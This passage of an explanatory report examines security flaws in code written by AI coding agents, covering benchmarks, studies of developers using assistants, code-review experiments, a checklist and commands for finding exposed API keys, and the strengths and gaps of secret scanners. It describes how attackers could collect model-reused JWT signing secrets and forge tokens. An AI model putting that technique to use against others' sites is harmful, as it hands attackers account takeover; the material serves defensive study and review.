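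Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores, though the tasks come from university research. Small differences in the table mean little, because Endor Labs' security score for the agent and model in the first row is four points lower than the score Zhao and colleagues found for the same combination.

The improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Fable 5.1 is far too large to dismiss in this way, but only 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure. A user who tested only whether the feature worked would also have accepted the other 89, which still had the flaw.

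Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had recalled the original fix from its training data. The published percentages fit 116 working and 66 secure solutions out of 179 tasks, which suggests that the removed solutions counted as failures. Fable 5.2's lower score for working code therefore probably doesn't mean that it programs less well. The fixes in SusVibes are public, so newer models are increasingly likely to have been trained on them. Part of the rise in scores could come from memorized fixes that Endor Labs' checks did not detect.

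The program used to run the model may also affect the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working and secure code for 20.7% of the tasks in the code editor Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code. This six-point gap is weak evidence, because Endor Labs and Zhao and colleagues got results four points apart for the same model and program.

*AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reports slow improvement, with many failures remaining. Claude and GPT-6 were at the top of the ranking.

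These scores don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. A human developer got every SusVibes task wrong at first, so the original human versions would score zero for security. *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, is designed to allow fairer comparisons by recreating the situations in which human developers introduced flaws. Its 105 C and C++ tasks come from 41 projects.

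### Secrets in the benchmarks and in generated apps

None of these benchmarks tests for a secret key in the browser, so a high score is no reason to trust an agent with an API key. BaxBench covers only server code, and its prompts tell the model which environment variable holds the application's secret. SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness in Python projects, but not the standard category for hard-coded credentials. SecureVibeBench has no web pages. Andročec's two critical findings come closest to this case, but those secrets were in server code that visitors never received.

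The omission matters because SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* lists exposed secrets among the most common problems in an analysis of AI-generated apps, conducted by the automated security-testing service Xint. A simple, direct test would be to put a dummy key in a project's settings, ask an agent for the chat page, check that the chat works, and search the bundle and the browser's requests for the key.

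The evidence is better on secrets that models make up themselves. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) describes more than 20,000 web apps that the security company generated with various language models. Each model reused its own set of secrets across apps. The repeated secrets included strings for signing JWTs and placeholder passwords such as `password123` and `admin123`.

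This makes a hard-coded secret dangerous even if nobody outside the project sees the code. An attacker can have a popular model build a few dozen apps and collect the signing secrets it writes. The attacker then opens an ordinary account on a site that may have been built with the same model and receives a JWT. They can try each collected secret on their own computer to see whether it reproduces the token's signature. The site receives no unusual requests, so limiting login attempts doesn't help. If a secret matches, the attacker can sign tokens for any user.

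Invicti published its results in November 2025, so newer models may behave differently, perhaps using placeholders less often. With any model, a signing secret should come from a random number generator, which most programming languages include, not from text written by a language model.

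## What human reviewers catch, and how to review for exposed keys

An insecure line from a code assistant does harm only if the user accepts and publishes it. Most of the experiments in the previous section did not include users. The first two studies to compare people working with and without an assistant reached different conclusions about security.

### Two early studies with different results

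In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly university students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Thirty-three, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI code model. The other 14 could not, but everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
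|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results. After adjusting for experience and security training, the assistant's overall effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the five tasks showed a significant effect on its own.

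People with access to the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, for every task. One person asked it for a function that would refuse files outside `/safedir` and accepted code that only checked whether the path began with that name. The path `/safedir/../private.txt` passes that check. On this task, people who gave secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5 on average, and people who gave insecure answers rated it at 4.0.

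Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half had an assistant that also used a Codex model, and this group had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code. The researchers set out to rule out a 10% increase in severe bugs with an assistant. They succeeded for functions that compiled, but narrowly failed for functions that also passed the tests. The study is often misquoted as finding up to 10% more severe bugs with an assistant.

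The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement, as *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) also suggests. In the C program, the main danger was careless memory handling, and students made those mistakes without the assistant's help. They typed 60% of the code themselves, and that code held 63% of the bugs. Perry's C task didn't show a clear harm either. Encryption and signing are different because a secure answer depends on choosing the right library and options. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure, and someone who took its code directly had no reason to read the warning.

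Both studies used models that are now very old, and the participants read and edited code themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who accept a whole application from an agent.

### How people check code now

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without it. The tasks were to connect securely to a server and to let a desktop application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account. With Copilot, 20 of 22 Gmail solutions worked, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the participants knew that the researchers would judge security.

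The Gmail task comes closest to an exposed key. Participants typed the application's OAuth client secret into the code or left it in an unencrypted local file. Mousavi and colleagues treat this as a storage mistake, but a desktop application runs on the user's device, so encrypting the secret would not protect it, for the same reason that encrypting a key in a bundle would not.

Only two of the 44 participants asked Copilot about security in their own words. One asked it to review the finished Gmail code for security, received advice to store credentials safely, and stopped without following it. Participants acknowledged that their solution was insecure in only 11 of the 88 self-assessments.

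Experienced developers seem to check more carefully when they know the subject. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 of them use coding agents. Nine worked within their expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, one of whom was building a login system, had unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead. They watched its decisions and the program's behavior but didn't necessarily read the code. The sample is small, and people may be more careful with a researcher watching, but the pattern is worrying for web security because a developer who knows databases well might not review the browser code that contains the key.

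*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among professionals, novices and non-programmers. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only respondents who said they never do were non-programmers. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look right and still be wrong, but non-programmers were more likely to give up on a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

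These answers probably overstate the amount of checking that would reveal an exposed key. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a check, and all three groups tended to agree that they run the code to see whether it works, which the chat page does even with its key exposed.

Written accounts of vibe coding give mixed evidence about whether people check the code. In the accounts that *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) collected, skipping checks was the most common practice, at 36%, compared with 29% for manual testing or editing. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) found human review mentioned in 108 of 151 sources, but cautions that this count doesn't show whether review works.

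*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyzes real sessions with coding agents, offers indirect evidence that human involvement may prevent some security flaws. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, found new vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits at about 3.8 times the rate for commits that people wrote alone, but at only about 1.2 times that rate in commits that people and agents wrote together. The difference may also arise because people hand over different kinds of work when they let an agent do everything.

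Telling people to be wary of the assistant has not worked well. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Serafini and colleagues had 76 people use a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, a broken hashing method. Warnings did not overcome their reliance on the chatbot. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 people reviewing code. A label saying a language model had written the code made them take longer, but they examined it no more thoroughly.

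### Planted flaws in code review

Reviewers find more security problems when asked to look for them. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) began by measuring what reviewers find unprompted. The 146 participants, most of whom worked in software, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker add commands to a database query. For the other 66, it lacked a check on a quantity, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number.

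In the first review, 52 of 80 people (65%) found the injection flaw, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. On a second look, 13 more people found the injection flaw and seven more found the missing check. The remaining 60 of the 146 people (41%) never found the flaw in their code.

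Both flaws come from trusting user input. The injection was easier to find because it follows a pattern that many developers have seen in textbooks. Some of those who missed the quantity check had mistaken an ordinary bug nearby for the vulnerability.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked some reviewers to look for security problems from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. When a database request failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5.

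| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers who were asked to look for security problems found the logged password about 15 times as often as those who weren't, and MD5 about three times as often. The paper's summary says asking made detection eight times as likely, but that figure compares odds rather than detection rates.

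The logged password resembles an exposed key because in both cases a routine-looking line of code puts a secret where it shouldn't be. The only person who noticed it without being prompted worked at a bank that warns its staff about card numbers in logs. Even among the people looking for security problems, more than half missed it.

The checklists did not measurably improve detection, although both included items that pointed to the two flaws. A checklist can direct reviewers to a line without giving them the knowledge to judge it. Lack of knowledge was the most common reason reviewers gave for missing the MD5 flaw.

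### Why an exposed key is easy to miss

Neither review experiment included a key in browser code, which may be harder to spot than the flaws they did include. Suppose a reviewer receives the change that made the chat page work:

```diff
- apiKey: import.meta.env.OPENAI_API_KEY,
+ apiKey: import.meta.env.VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY,
```

The new line looks like good practice because it reads the key from a setting instead of containing it. The key doesn't appear in the change, since it is stored in the `.env` file, which Git ignores. The chat also now works when the reviewer runs the page. But Vite puts the values of variables with the `VITE_` prefix into the code it builds for the browser, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can't see the problem by reading the change.

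The line may also be hard to find in a very large change. Reviewers in the two experiments missed many flaws in about 150 lines of code, while the applications that Deng and colleagues collected typically had thousands. An agent can write much of such an application in one session. Even a reviewer who reads all of it won't find the key's value, because it appears only after the build. So a review for exposed keys has to include what the build tool produces, what the browser sends, and what the servers allow.

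### A review procedure, applied to the chat page

None of these studies tested the following eight-check procedure, and the failure of the checklists is a reason for some caution. But those checklists contained questions about code that reviewers were already reading, while most of these checks produce new evidence, such as the text of the bundle or a response from the database.

| Check | What it can find that the earlier checks miss | Can a non-programmer do it? |
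|---|---|---|
| List every outside service | Services that the latest code change doesn't mention | Yes |
| Ask which machine makes each call | Secret keys that the browser uses, whatever the settings are called | With help |
| Check the names of settings | Secrets with a public prefix that no code uses yet | Yes |
| Build the app and search the bundle | Keys that a build option or add-on inserted | Yes, by searching the live site instead |
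| Watch the network panel | Keys that a server sends after the page loads, and disguised keys in use | Yes |
| Test the database as a signed-out visitor | Open tables behind a key that may be public | With help |
| Search the repository's history | Keys that someone has deleted from the current code | With help |
| Test the proxy's limits | Ways for strangers to spend money without having the key | In part |

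To find which outside services a JavaScript project uses, a reviewer can check `package.json`, which lists the project's libraries, and search the code for `https://`, which finds many calls made without a library. Someone who doesn't program can list every account they opened and every key they copied while building the app. The chat page, for example, uses OpenAI for replies and Supabase for logins and stored conversations.

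In a Vite project, the code that the page imports runs in the browser. In Next.js, files marked `"use client"` go to the browser along with the code they import, while a route such as the proxy runs on the server. The original chat page calls both services from the browser, which is fine for Supabase's publishable key but wrong for the OpenAI key, whatever the setting is called. A non-programmer can ask the assistant which machine makes each call and confirm the answer in the browser's network panel.

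The reviewer should check the variable names in `.env`, in variants such as `.env.production`, and on the hosting service's settings page, which often supplies the values for the live site. For each name that begins with `VITE_` or `NEXT_PUBLIC_`, the reviewer should ask whether a stranger may have the value. `VITE_SUPABASE_PUBLISHABLE_KEY` is safe to share, but `VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY` is not. The reviewer should also check the build configuration, because it can change which variables reach the browser.

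**Bundle.** Harmless markers show which settings the build tool publishes. These commands, for macOS or Linux, put a different marker in each of two settings, build the chat page and search the result:

```sh
OPENAI_API_KEY=MARK-1 VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY=MARK-2 npm run build
grep -rno "MARK-[0-9]" dist
```

The search finds only `MARK-2`. A full test gives every setting its own marker. A marker in `GEMINI_API_KEY` would have revealed the CortexScope leak.

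Markers don't reveal a key that someone typed directly into the code, so the reviewer should also search for the prefixes of real keys, such as `sk-` and `sb_secret_`. Searching for `sk-` will produce some false alarms, such as `task-list`. Searching for `c2st` is also worthwhile because OpenAI keys encoded in Base64 start with it. In a Next.js project, the browser files to search are in `.next/static`. The secret scanners in the next section automate much of this search.

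A non-programmer can open the live site in Chrome, open the developer tools and press Ctrl+Shift+F (Command+Option+F on a Mac) to search all the files the page has loaded. The search misses files that load only when a visitor uses a particular feature.

**Network panel.** The reviewer opens the site in a private window, opens the network panel and tries every feature, because many requests appear only when a feature needs them. On the original chat page, sending one message produces a request to `api.openai.com` with this header:

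```
Authorization: Bearer sk-FAKE-0000
```

On the repaired page, the message goes to `/api/chat`, and no OpenAI key appears. The reviewer should check the replies as carefully as the requests, because replies can also contain credentials, as they did in two of Gorijala's cases. The reviewer should then sign in and repeat the test, since some features work only for users with accounts.

**Database.** None of the checks so far would reveal a missing access rule. To test for one, the owner first adds a test message, because an empty table returns an empty list whatever its rules are. The owner then requests messages without signing in, filling in the project's own address and publishable key:

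```sh
curl "https://PROJECT.supabase.co/rest/v1/messages?select=*&limit=5" \
  -H "apikey: sb_publishable_FAKE"
```

The test should return an empty list or a refusal. If it returns any messages, strangers can read them. The owner should repeat the test for every table and try to change a test row, since Moltbook's posts could still be edited after the first repairs. A second test account can show whether one signed-in user can read another's messages. Testers should run these tests only on a database they own or have permission to test.

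**History.** Deleting a key from a file leaves it in earlier commits, where anyone with access to the repository can find it. Two commands search for it:

```sh
git log --all --oneline -- .env
git log --all --oneline -S "sk-FAKE"
```

The first search lists the commits that changed `.env`, and the second lists those that added or removed the given text. Searching for only the opening characters of a real key is enough, and it keeps the full key out of the terminal's history. Both searches find nothing for the chat page, because its `.env` file was never committed to Git. If a key turns up in a public repository, the owner should assume that someone has copied it.

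**Proxy.** Once the key is on a server, the reviewer sends the proxy a question without signing in:

```sh
curl -i -X POST https://example.com/api/chat \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -d '{"question":"hello"}'
```

The proxy from the first section should refuse a signed-out request with status 401. If the model answers, the login check is missing or broken. Looking at the page while signed out isn't enough, because it may hide the question box while the server still accepts questions.

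To test the allowance, the reviewer can limit a test account to two questions and ask three. The third should fail with status 429. The reviewer can also send one request with a damaged login cookie and another while the login service is unavailable, because a login check can fail open, as METR's did. A non-programmer can check that the OpenAI account has a monthly limit with hard enforcement.

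## How secret scanners work and what they miss

A secret scanner automates the search for `sk-` and other key prefixes. It can search code, files or web traffic, often with hundreds of rules that are stricter than those used in a search by hand. Scanners use some mix of matching fixed patterns, measuring randomness, looking at nearby words, and checking the key with the service that issued it.

### Fixed patterns

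Many services give their keys a recognizable format, often with a prefix. This simplified rule for OpenAI keys is a regular expression, a compact notation for describing text:

```
\bsk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20,}\b
```

The pattern matches `sk-` followed by at least 20 letters, digits, underscores or hyphens. The `\b` at each end requires a boundary between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and anything else. `task-list`, a false alarm in the search by hand, doesn't match because a letter comes before the `s` and too little text follows the hyphen. The fake key `sk-FAKE-0000` is also too short, but a real key is long enough to match.

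GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for credentials from specific providers. GitHub also has general patterns for secrets like private encryption keys, and it uses an AI model to look for ordinary passwords, which have no fixed format.

A rule can miss a key because of the characters around it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated artificial keys from each rule's pattern and put them in different surroundings, such as a quoted string or a function call. The rules in one scanner, which Mishra had developed, recognized at least 99.8% of the keys in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52% of keys that ended in a hyphen.

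The simplified rule above has the same flaw. If a key ends in a hyphen and is followed by a quotation mark, there is no word boundary between them because neither is a word character. The rule then matches everything except the final hyphen. If the scanner checked this shortened key with OpenAI, OpenAI would reject it, and the scanner would report a working key as invalid. A rule that requires an exact length would miss the key entirely. Mishra calculates that the flaw affects one in 64 keys in one common format and no keys in another.

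Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, had a different defect in the version Mishra tested. It accepts only certain characters after a key. When a different character followed, it missed six of the nine credential types it can otherwise detect. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognized the fewest types. The three scanners' overall recall did not differ significantly, so the tests are better evidence about particular rules than about which scanner to choose. Mishra's first attempted fix made two rules miss keys they had previously caught, so anyone who writes a custom rule should test it on keys with several endings and in several kinds of surrounding text.

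### Shannon entropy

Some keys have no prefix but look random. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its different characters:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string taken up by character $i$, and $H$ is in bits per character. In `password`, the letter `s` appears twice among eight characters and the other six letters appear once each:

$$H = 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 3 + \tfrac{2}{8} \cdot 2 = 2.75$$

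The string `q7Zk2MxP9vLd4RtB` has 16 characters, all different, so each has a share of 1/16:

$$H = 16 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} \cdot 4 = 4$$

With a threshold of 3.5 bits, which Gorijala uses, a scanner would flag the second string and ignore the first.

Scanners that flag strings by their entropy, a measure of randomness, can't distinguish a secret from any other random-looking string. Build tools often give a bundle a name like `index-3f9a1c7be2d80456.js`, which includes a fingerprint of the contents so that browsers notice when the file changes. That fingerprint has 16 different characters, so its entropy is exactly 4 bits per character. It is publicly visible in the page's code and doesn't give access to anything.

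Entropy checks also miss short secrets. A string of 11 characters can score at most log₂ 11, or about 3.46, so a threshold of 3.5 excludes every password of that length or shorter, including `password123`, which Invicti found in apps that language models had generated.

### Nearby words

A scanner can reduce false alarms by checking the name the code gives a value. For example, keys for Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway for controlling access to APIs, are 32 hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f), and so are many file fingerprints. Such a value is much more likely to be a key if it is named `subscriptionKey`.

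*SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes an open-source scanner that combines these methods. The scanner has 134 rules for distinctive formats and 52 that also require a provider's name or a similar word near the value. For other values, it considers both their names and their entropy.

The compression step in a build can remove this evidence. Gorijala gives an example in which the source code contains the first line and the bundle contains the second:

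```js
const subscriptionKey = "abc123xyz789";
const a={b:"abc123xyz789"};
```

The chat page's bundle still has the word `apiKey` in front of the key, because OpenAI's library expects an option with that name.

### Verification with the issuer

A scanner can send the issuing service a harmless request that requires a valid key. If the service accepts the request, the scanner has confirmed that the key works. GitHub calls this a validity check and has extended it to OpenAI keys (*Secret scanning adds validity checks for Stripe, Telegram, SendGrid, and more*, 2024). GitHub can't do the same for ordinary passwords or private encryption keys.

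Verifying a key with its issuer leaves a record there and may set off an alarm, so Gorijala argues that scanners used in security tests should not do it. Services may also block a scanner that checks many keys. Demir and colleagues suspect that Alibaba, Razorpay and Twilio blocked them while they were monitoring exposed keys.

A successful check shows that a key is active, but not how much harm someone could do with it. One site owner told Demir and colleagues that its public AWS key could only add records to a single data stream. A stranger could still send junk data or run up costs with it, but couldn't read the owner's files.

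### From 2 million candidates to 1,748 keys

In their search of popular websites, Demir and colleagues first ran TruffleHog without verification. For the 14 services they studied, it reported about 2 million strings that might be credentials. The issuers confirmed 1,748 of them, or 0.09%. The share varied enormously by service:

| Service | Candidates | Verified | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
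| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 84.9% |
| Slack | 130 | 66 | 50.8% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42.4% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17.5% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% |
| GitHub | About 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% |

A Telegram token is a number, a colon and a string of letters and digits, a combination that rarely occurs by chance. The rule for GitHub matched any 40 hexadecimal digits, so it could also match session numbers, tracking codes and file fingerprints, which often have that form and are common on web pages.

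The verified share is as low as 0.09% mostly because of the GitHub rule. It rises to 3.1% when GitHub candidates are excluded, and to 21% (1,609 of 7,518 candidates) when Cloudflare candidates are excluded too.

Even 21% understates how often the rules found real keys. Demir and colleagues attribute the unverified candidates for services with distinctive key formats, such as Stripe, OpenAI and AWS, to real keys that their owners had revoked or replaced before the check. The verified share is therefore the precision only for someone looking for keys an attacker can use today. A revoked or replaced key is still a true finding when checking whether a site leaks keys, and its owner should look into it because the build step that published the old key may publish the new one.

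These numbers don't measure recall, because nobody knows how many keys the scan missed. The team notes that TruffleHog may miss keys that a page assembles from pieces after it loads.

### Where a scanner can run

The same rule can succeed or fail on the chat page depending on which files the scanner reads.

| Place | What the scanner reads | Does it catch the chat page's key? |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | The code that the user or agent submits | Only if that includes `.env` |
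| Commit | The changes that Git is about to save | No, but a rule about setting names can flag the mistake |
| Push | The commits on their way to GitHub | No |
| Build output | The finished bundle | Yes, before publication |
| Live site | Everything the browser receives | Yes, after publication |

Coding agents can now ask GitHub to scan code for secrets before they commit it. They connect to GitHub through MCP, the standard for linking agents to outside tools. GitHub made the feature generally available in May for repositories with its Secret Protection product (GitHub, 2026). According to the March preview announcement (GitHub, 2026), the agent runs the scan when the user's prompts or instructions call for it. Someone who never thinks about exposed keys won't ask for a scan, so the request belongs in the project's standing instructions.

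For the chat page, the scan would find the key only if the agent submitted the `.env` file. The user might then dismiss the alert, because `.env` is a normal place to keep a key. The mistake is the `VITE_` prefix, which a rule for OpenAI keys doesn't check.

Git can run a scanner automatically at each commit, which catches a key in the source code before it enters the project's history. The scanner would find no key in the chat page's commit, which contains only the name of the setting.

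Demir and colleagues recommend that developers also reject commits that refer directly to sensitive settings. A rule for this purpose might be:

```
(VITE|NEXT_PUBLIC)_\w*(OPENAI|SECRET|SERVICE_ROLE)
```

A check based on variable names would flag `VITE_OPENAI_API_KEY` but not `VITE_SUPABASE_PUBLISHABLE_KEY`. It would miss a vaguer name such as `VITE_AI_KEY`, as well as the `define` line that published CortexScope's key.

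**Build output.** The rule for OpenAI keys can find the chat page's key in the bundle. Gorijala recommends scanning the finished files and stopping publication if the scan finds a secret. The scan has to cover the files that will go online, because a clean scan of a test build with a dummy key doesn't show whether the published version contains a real one.

A scanner for live sites reads what the server sends to the browser. SecretSifter does this as a browser extension, as a desktop program, or inside Burp Suite, a tool security testers use to inspect web traffic. It reads scripts that load later, replies from the server and, if the tester turns this on, requests the browser sends. It would find the chat page's key in the bundle, and again in the header of a chat request. By then, any visitor could have copied the key. A live scan misses features the tester never opens.

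### GitHub's push protection

A push sends commits from a developer's computer to a shared repository. GitHub's push protection blocks the push if it detects a secret in those commits, and it tells the developer why. GitHub's *What is push protection?* describes two versions. The user-level version is on by default and covers pushes to public repositories, while the repository-level version is off by default and requires GitHub Secret Protection.

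The protection also covers files uploaded through the website and changes made through GitHub's API. When an agent works through GitHub's MCP server, GitHub also blocks secrets in the agent's replies and actions, such as an attempt to paste a key into a public bug report.

Anyone with write access to a protected repository can normally override the block by choosing one of three reasons, though organizations can restrict who may do so. Choosing "I'll fix it later" leaves an open alert, while "It's used in tests" and "It's a false positive" create alerts that are already closed. If only the account version is turned on, an override creates no alert.

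GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* explains that push protection uses only the most identifiable patterns from GitHub's full list, to keep false alarms low, and may let older versions of a key through. GitHub reports two-part credentials, such as an AWS key ID and its secret, only when both parts are in the same file. If a very large push exceeds the scan's time limit, GitHub scans it afterwards. In public repositories, push protection skips any push over 50 MB.

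The list of detectors also changes. In March, GitHub added 28 detectors, including ones for Supabase and Vercel, a hosting service (*Secret scanning pattern updates*, 2026). It also turned on blocking by default for 39 detectors, so it may now block a key that it let through in February.

Push protection can't block the chat page's key, because the key is never in a commit.

### Five routes around a repository scan

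Gorijala describes five ways a key can reach users without a repository scan stopping it. One is build-time substitution, which published the chat page's key.

A deployment pipeline, the automated steps that build and publish an application, can insert the key even later. The repository contains only a placeholder, which the pipeline replaces with a value from its own settings:

```
In the repository:   apiKey: "#{OPENAI_KEY}#"
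On the live site:    apiKey: "sk-FAKE-0000"
```

A scan of the build output catches this key only if it runs after the replacement.

A key can also be in settings that the page fetches after loading or that the server writes into the page. Such a key may be in neither the repository nor the bundle, so finding it requires scanning the live site.

Scripts from other companies, such as support widgets and analytics tools, can expose keys. Demir and colleagues traced 16% of exposures to files from outside domains. The share was highest for OpenAI, at 24% of its distinct keys. Google Tag Manager, which site owners use to add scripts to their pages, served 20 different credentials, but the team thinks site owners' misconfigurations are the likely cause.

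Finally, secrets can get through because developers decide to ignore the scanner. Some keys, such as those for Google Maps, have to be in the browser, so teams get used to dismissing alerts about them. They may then dismiss an alert about a real secret because moving it to a server would take time they don't have. One respondent told Demir and colleagues that its developers had disguised keys mainly to stop scanning tools from flagging them. The developers used Base64 in older code and a scrambled string in newer code.

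Gorijala doesn't count how many keys were exposed through each of the five routes. In practice, the routes differ in where the key first becomes readable. An ignored alert is the only one that a stricter team could have prevented but a better repository scanner could not.

### Nine scanners on one organization's bundles

Gorijala also measured how many keys scanners find in a bundle. The test used 194 credentials from the 113 applications in the security test described earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 selected 247 candidates without access to any scanner's rules or results, and GPT-5.5 agreed with 207 of them. Human review then removed duplicates and errors and added 27 credentials that Claude had missed.

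| Scanner | Credentials found | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecretSifter | 151 | 77.8% | 24 | 86.3% |
| TruffleHog | 71 | 36.6% | 8 | 89.9% |
| SecretFinder | 63 | 32.5% | 1,402 | 4.3% |
| JSluice | 62 | 32.0% | 89 | 41.1% |
| Titus | 40 | 20.6% | 11 | 78.4% |
| JSMiner | 12 | 6.2% | 6 | 66.7% |
| Nuclei | 7 | 3.6% | 0 | 100% |
| Sensitive Discoverer | 7 | 3.6% | 8 | 46.7% |
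| Cariddi | 2 | 1.0% | 0 | 100% |

TruffleHog found 71 of the 194 credentials (its recall), and 71 of the 79 strings it reported were credentials (its precision). Nuclei raised no false alarms but missed 187 credentials, so precision alone is a poor guide. SecretFinder found almost as many credentials as TruffleHog, but a reviewer would have had to pick them out of nearly 1,500 reports, because its broad patterns also matched the fingerprints and internal identifiers that fill compressed code.

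SecretSifter's lead here probably comes more from its rules than from reading live traffic. Gorijala calls it "runtime-aware" to contrast it with static scanners, which read files, but all 194 credentials came from bundles that anyone could download. On a subset of 129 credentials, TruffleHog's recall rose from 7.0% to 49.6% when Gorijala added six rules for credential types common in these applications. SecretSifter found 75.2% of the same subset with its standard rules. The table's results for TruffleHog and three other scanners include the extra rules, so a team that installed those scanners without changes would probably have found fewer credentials than the table shows.

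All nine scanners missed the same 27 of the 194 credentials (13.9%). Human review added these 27, and GPT-5.5 did not check them. The figure also conflicts with the paper's breakdown by type. The eight types add up to 194, and SecretSifter's misses add up to only five, so at most five credentials could have gone undetected by all nine scanners. Gorijala attributes the mismatch to credentials with more than one type label, but then the types should add up to more than 194.

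In the same breakdown, TruffleHog found none of the 54 Azure API Management keys and none of the 37 encrypted configurations, although the six added rules included one for each type. Gorijala says that standard rule sets lack these formats, but that doesn't explain why the added rules failed. Until someone reproduces the test, the safest conclusion is that general scanners miss many credentials in bundles like these. The 13.9% figure is too uncertain to treat as the exact share that no tool can find.

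Gorijala developed SecretSifter and discloses this conflict of interest. He or she took some precautions, such as using a version of the tool released before the benchmark existed. But Gorijala had already found credentials in all 113 applications with the approach that SecretSifter automates, which may favor the tool. The applications also all belonged to one organization that relied heavily on Microsoft Azure. The chat page, with one OpenAI key in a familiar format, would be a far easier test.

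The *SecretSifter* paper reports similar results, with 79.8% recall and 86.8% precision on 198 values from 56 applications. Forty of those values are identifiers that are not secret by themselves, and Gorijala did not recalculate the results without them. If SecretSifter found all 40, its recall on the other 158 would be about 75%. This second test has the same author and also covers a single security engagement, so it does not independently confirm the first.

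### Reading the code, attacking the app and testing by hand

Exposed keys are only one kind of flaw, and tools that look for others also have gaps. In the comparison of apps built with and without security requirements, Andročec recorded which method found each of the 75 confirmed flaws:

| Method | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Static analysis only | 28 |
| Dynamic testing only | 24 |
| Testing by hand only | 11 |
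| More than one method | 12 |

Static analysis reads the source code without running it, so it can find a hard-coded secret or a debugging mode left on. Dynamic testing sends requests to the running application and can find a missing security header or an unsafe cookie. Andročec tested by hand for problems that depend on what the application is supposed to do, such as a customer being able to change the price of an order.

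Static analysis contributed to 38 of the 75 findings, so a team that used only static analysis would have missed about half. The overlap with manual testing was small partly because Andročec chose the manual tests to cover what the tools could not. The counts also weight every flaw equally, although 46 of the 75 were low in severity.

The more serious cases show why a person has to check the tools' results. No automated tool demonstrated that the hard-coded signing secret in the task-management API let an attacker take over accounts, but Andročec confirmed it by hand. The most severe automated alert, for SQL injection, was a false positive because the code already handled user input safely.

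### Why pattern scanners miss open databases

Suppose two copies of the repaired chat page are identical except that only one owner remembered to turn on row-level security for the `messages` table in the database. Both sites send visitors the same bundle with the same kind of publishable key. A pattern scanner can only match text that is present, so it can't detect a missing `enable row level security` line, which would belong in the database rather than the bundle anyway. If the scanner reports publishable keys, it raises a false alarm about the protected copy. If it ignores them, it gives no warning about the open one. Verifying that the key is active doesn't help, because it is active in both copies.

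Static analysis can flag an unprotected table if the repository contains the commands that set up the database. But it can't check tables created in Supabase's web dashboard, and a simple check would pass a policy whose condition is `true`.

Both kinds of open table can show up in a dynamic test, such as the signed-out database request in the review procedure.

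## AI models as security reviewers

A pattern scanner can't notice a missing access rule, but a language model sometimes can, by working out what the code ought to protect. Suppose the repaired chat page gains a server route that shows old conversations:

```js
export async function GET(request) {
  const user = await findUser(request);
  if (!user) return new Response("Please sign in", { status: 401 });

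  const id = new URL(request.url).searchParams.get("id");
  const messages = await loadConversation(id);
  return Response.json(messages);
}
```

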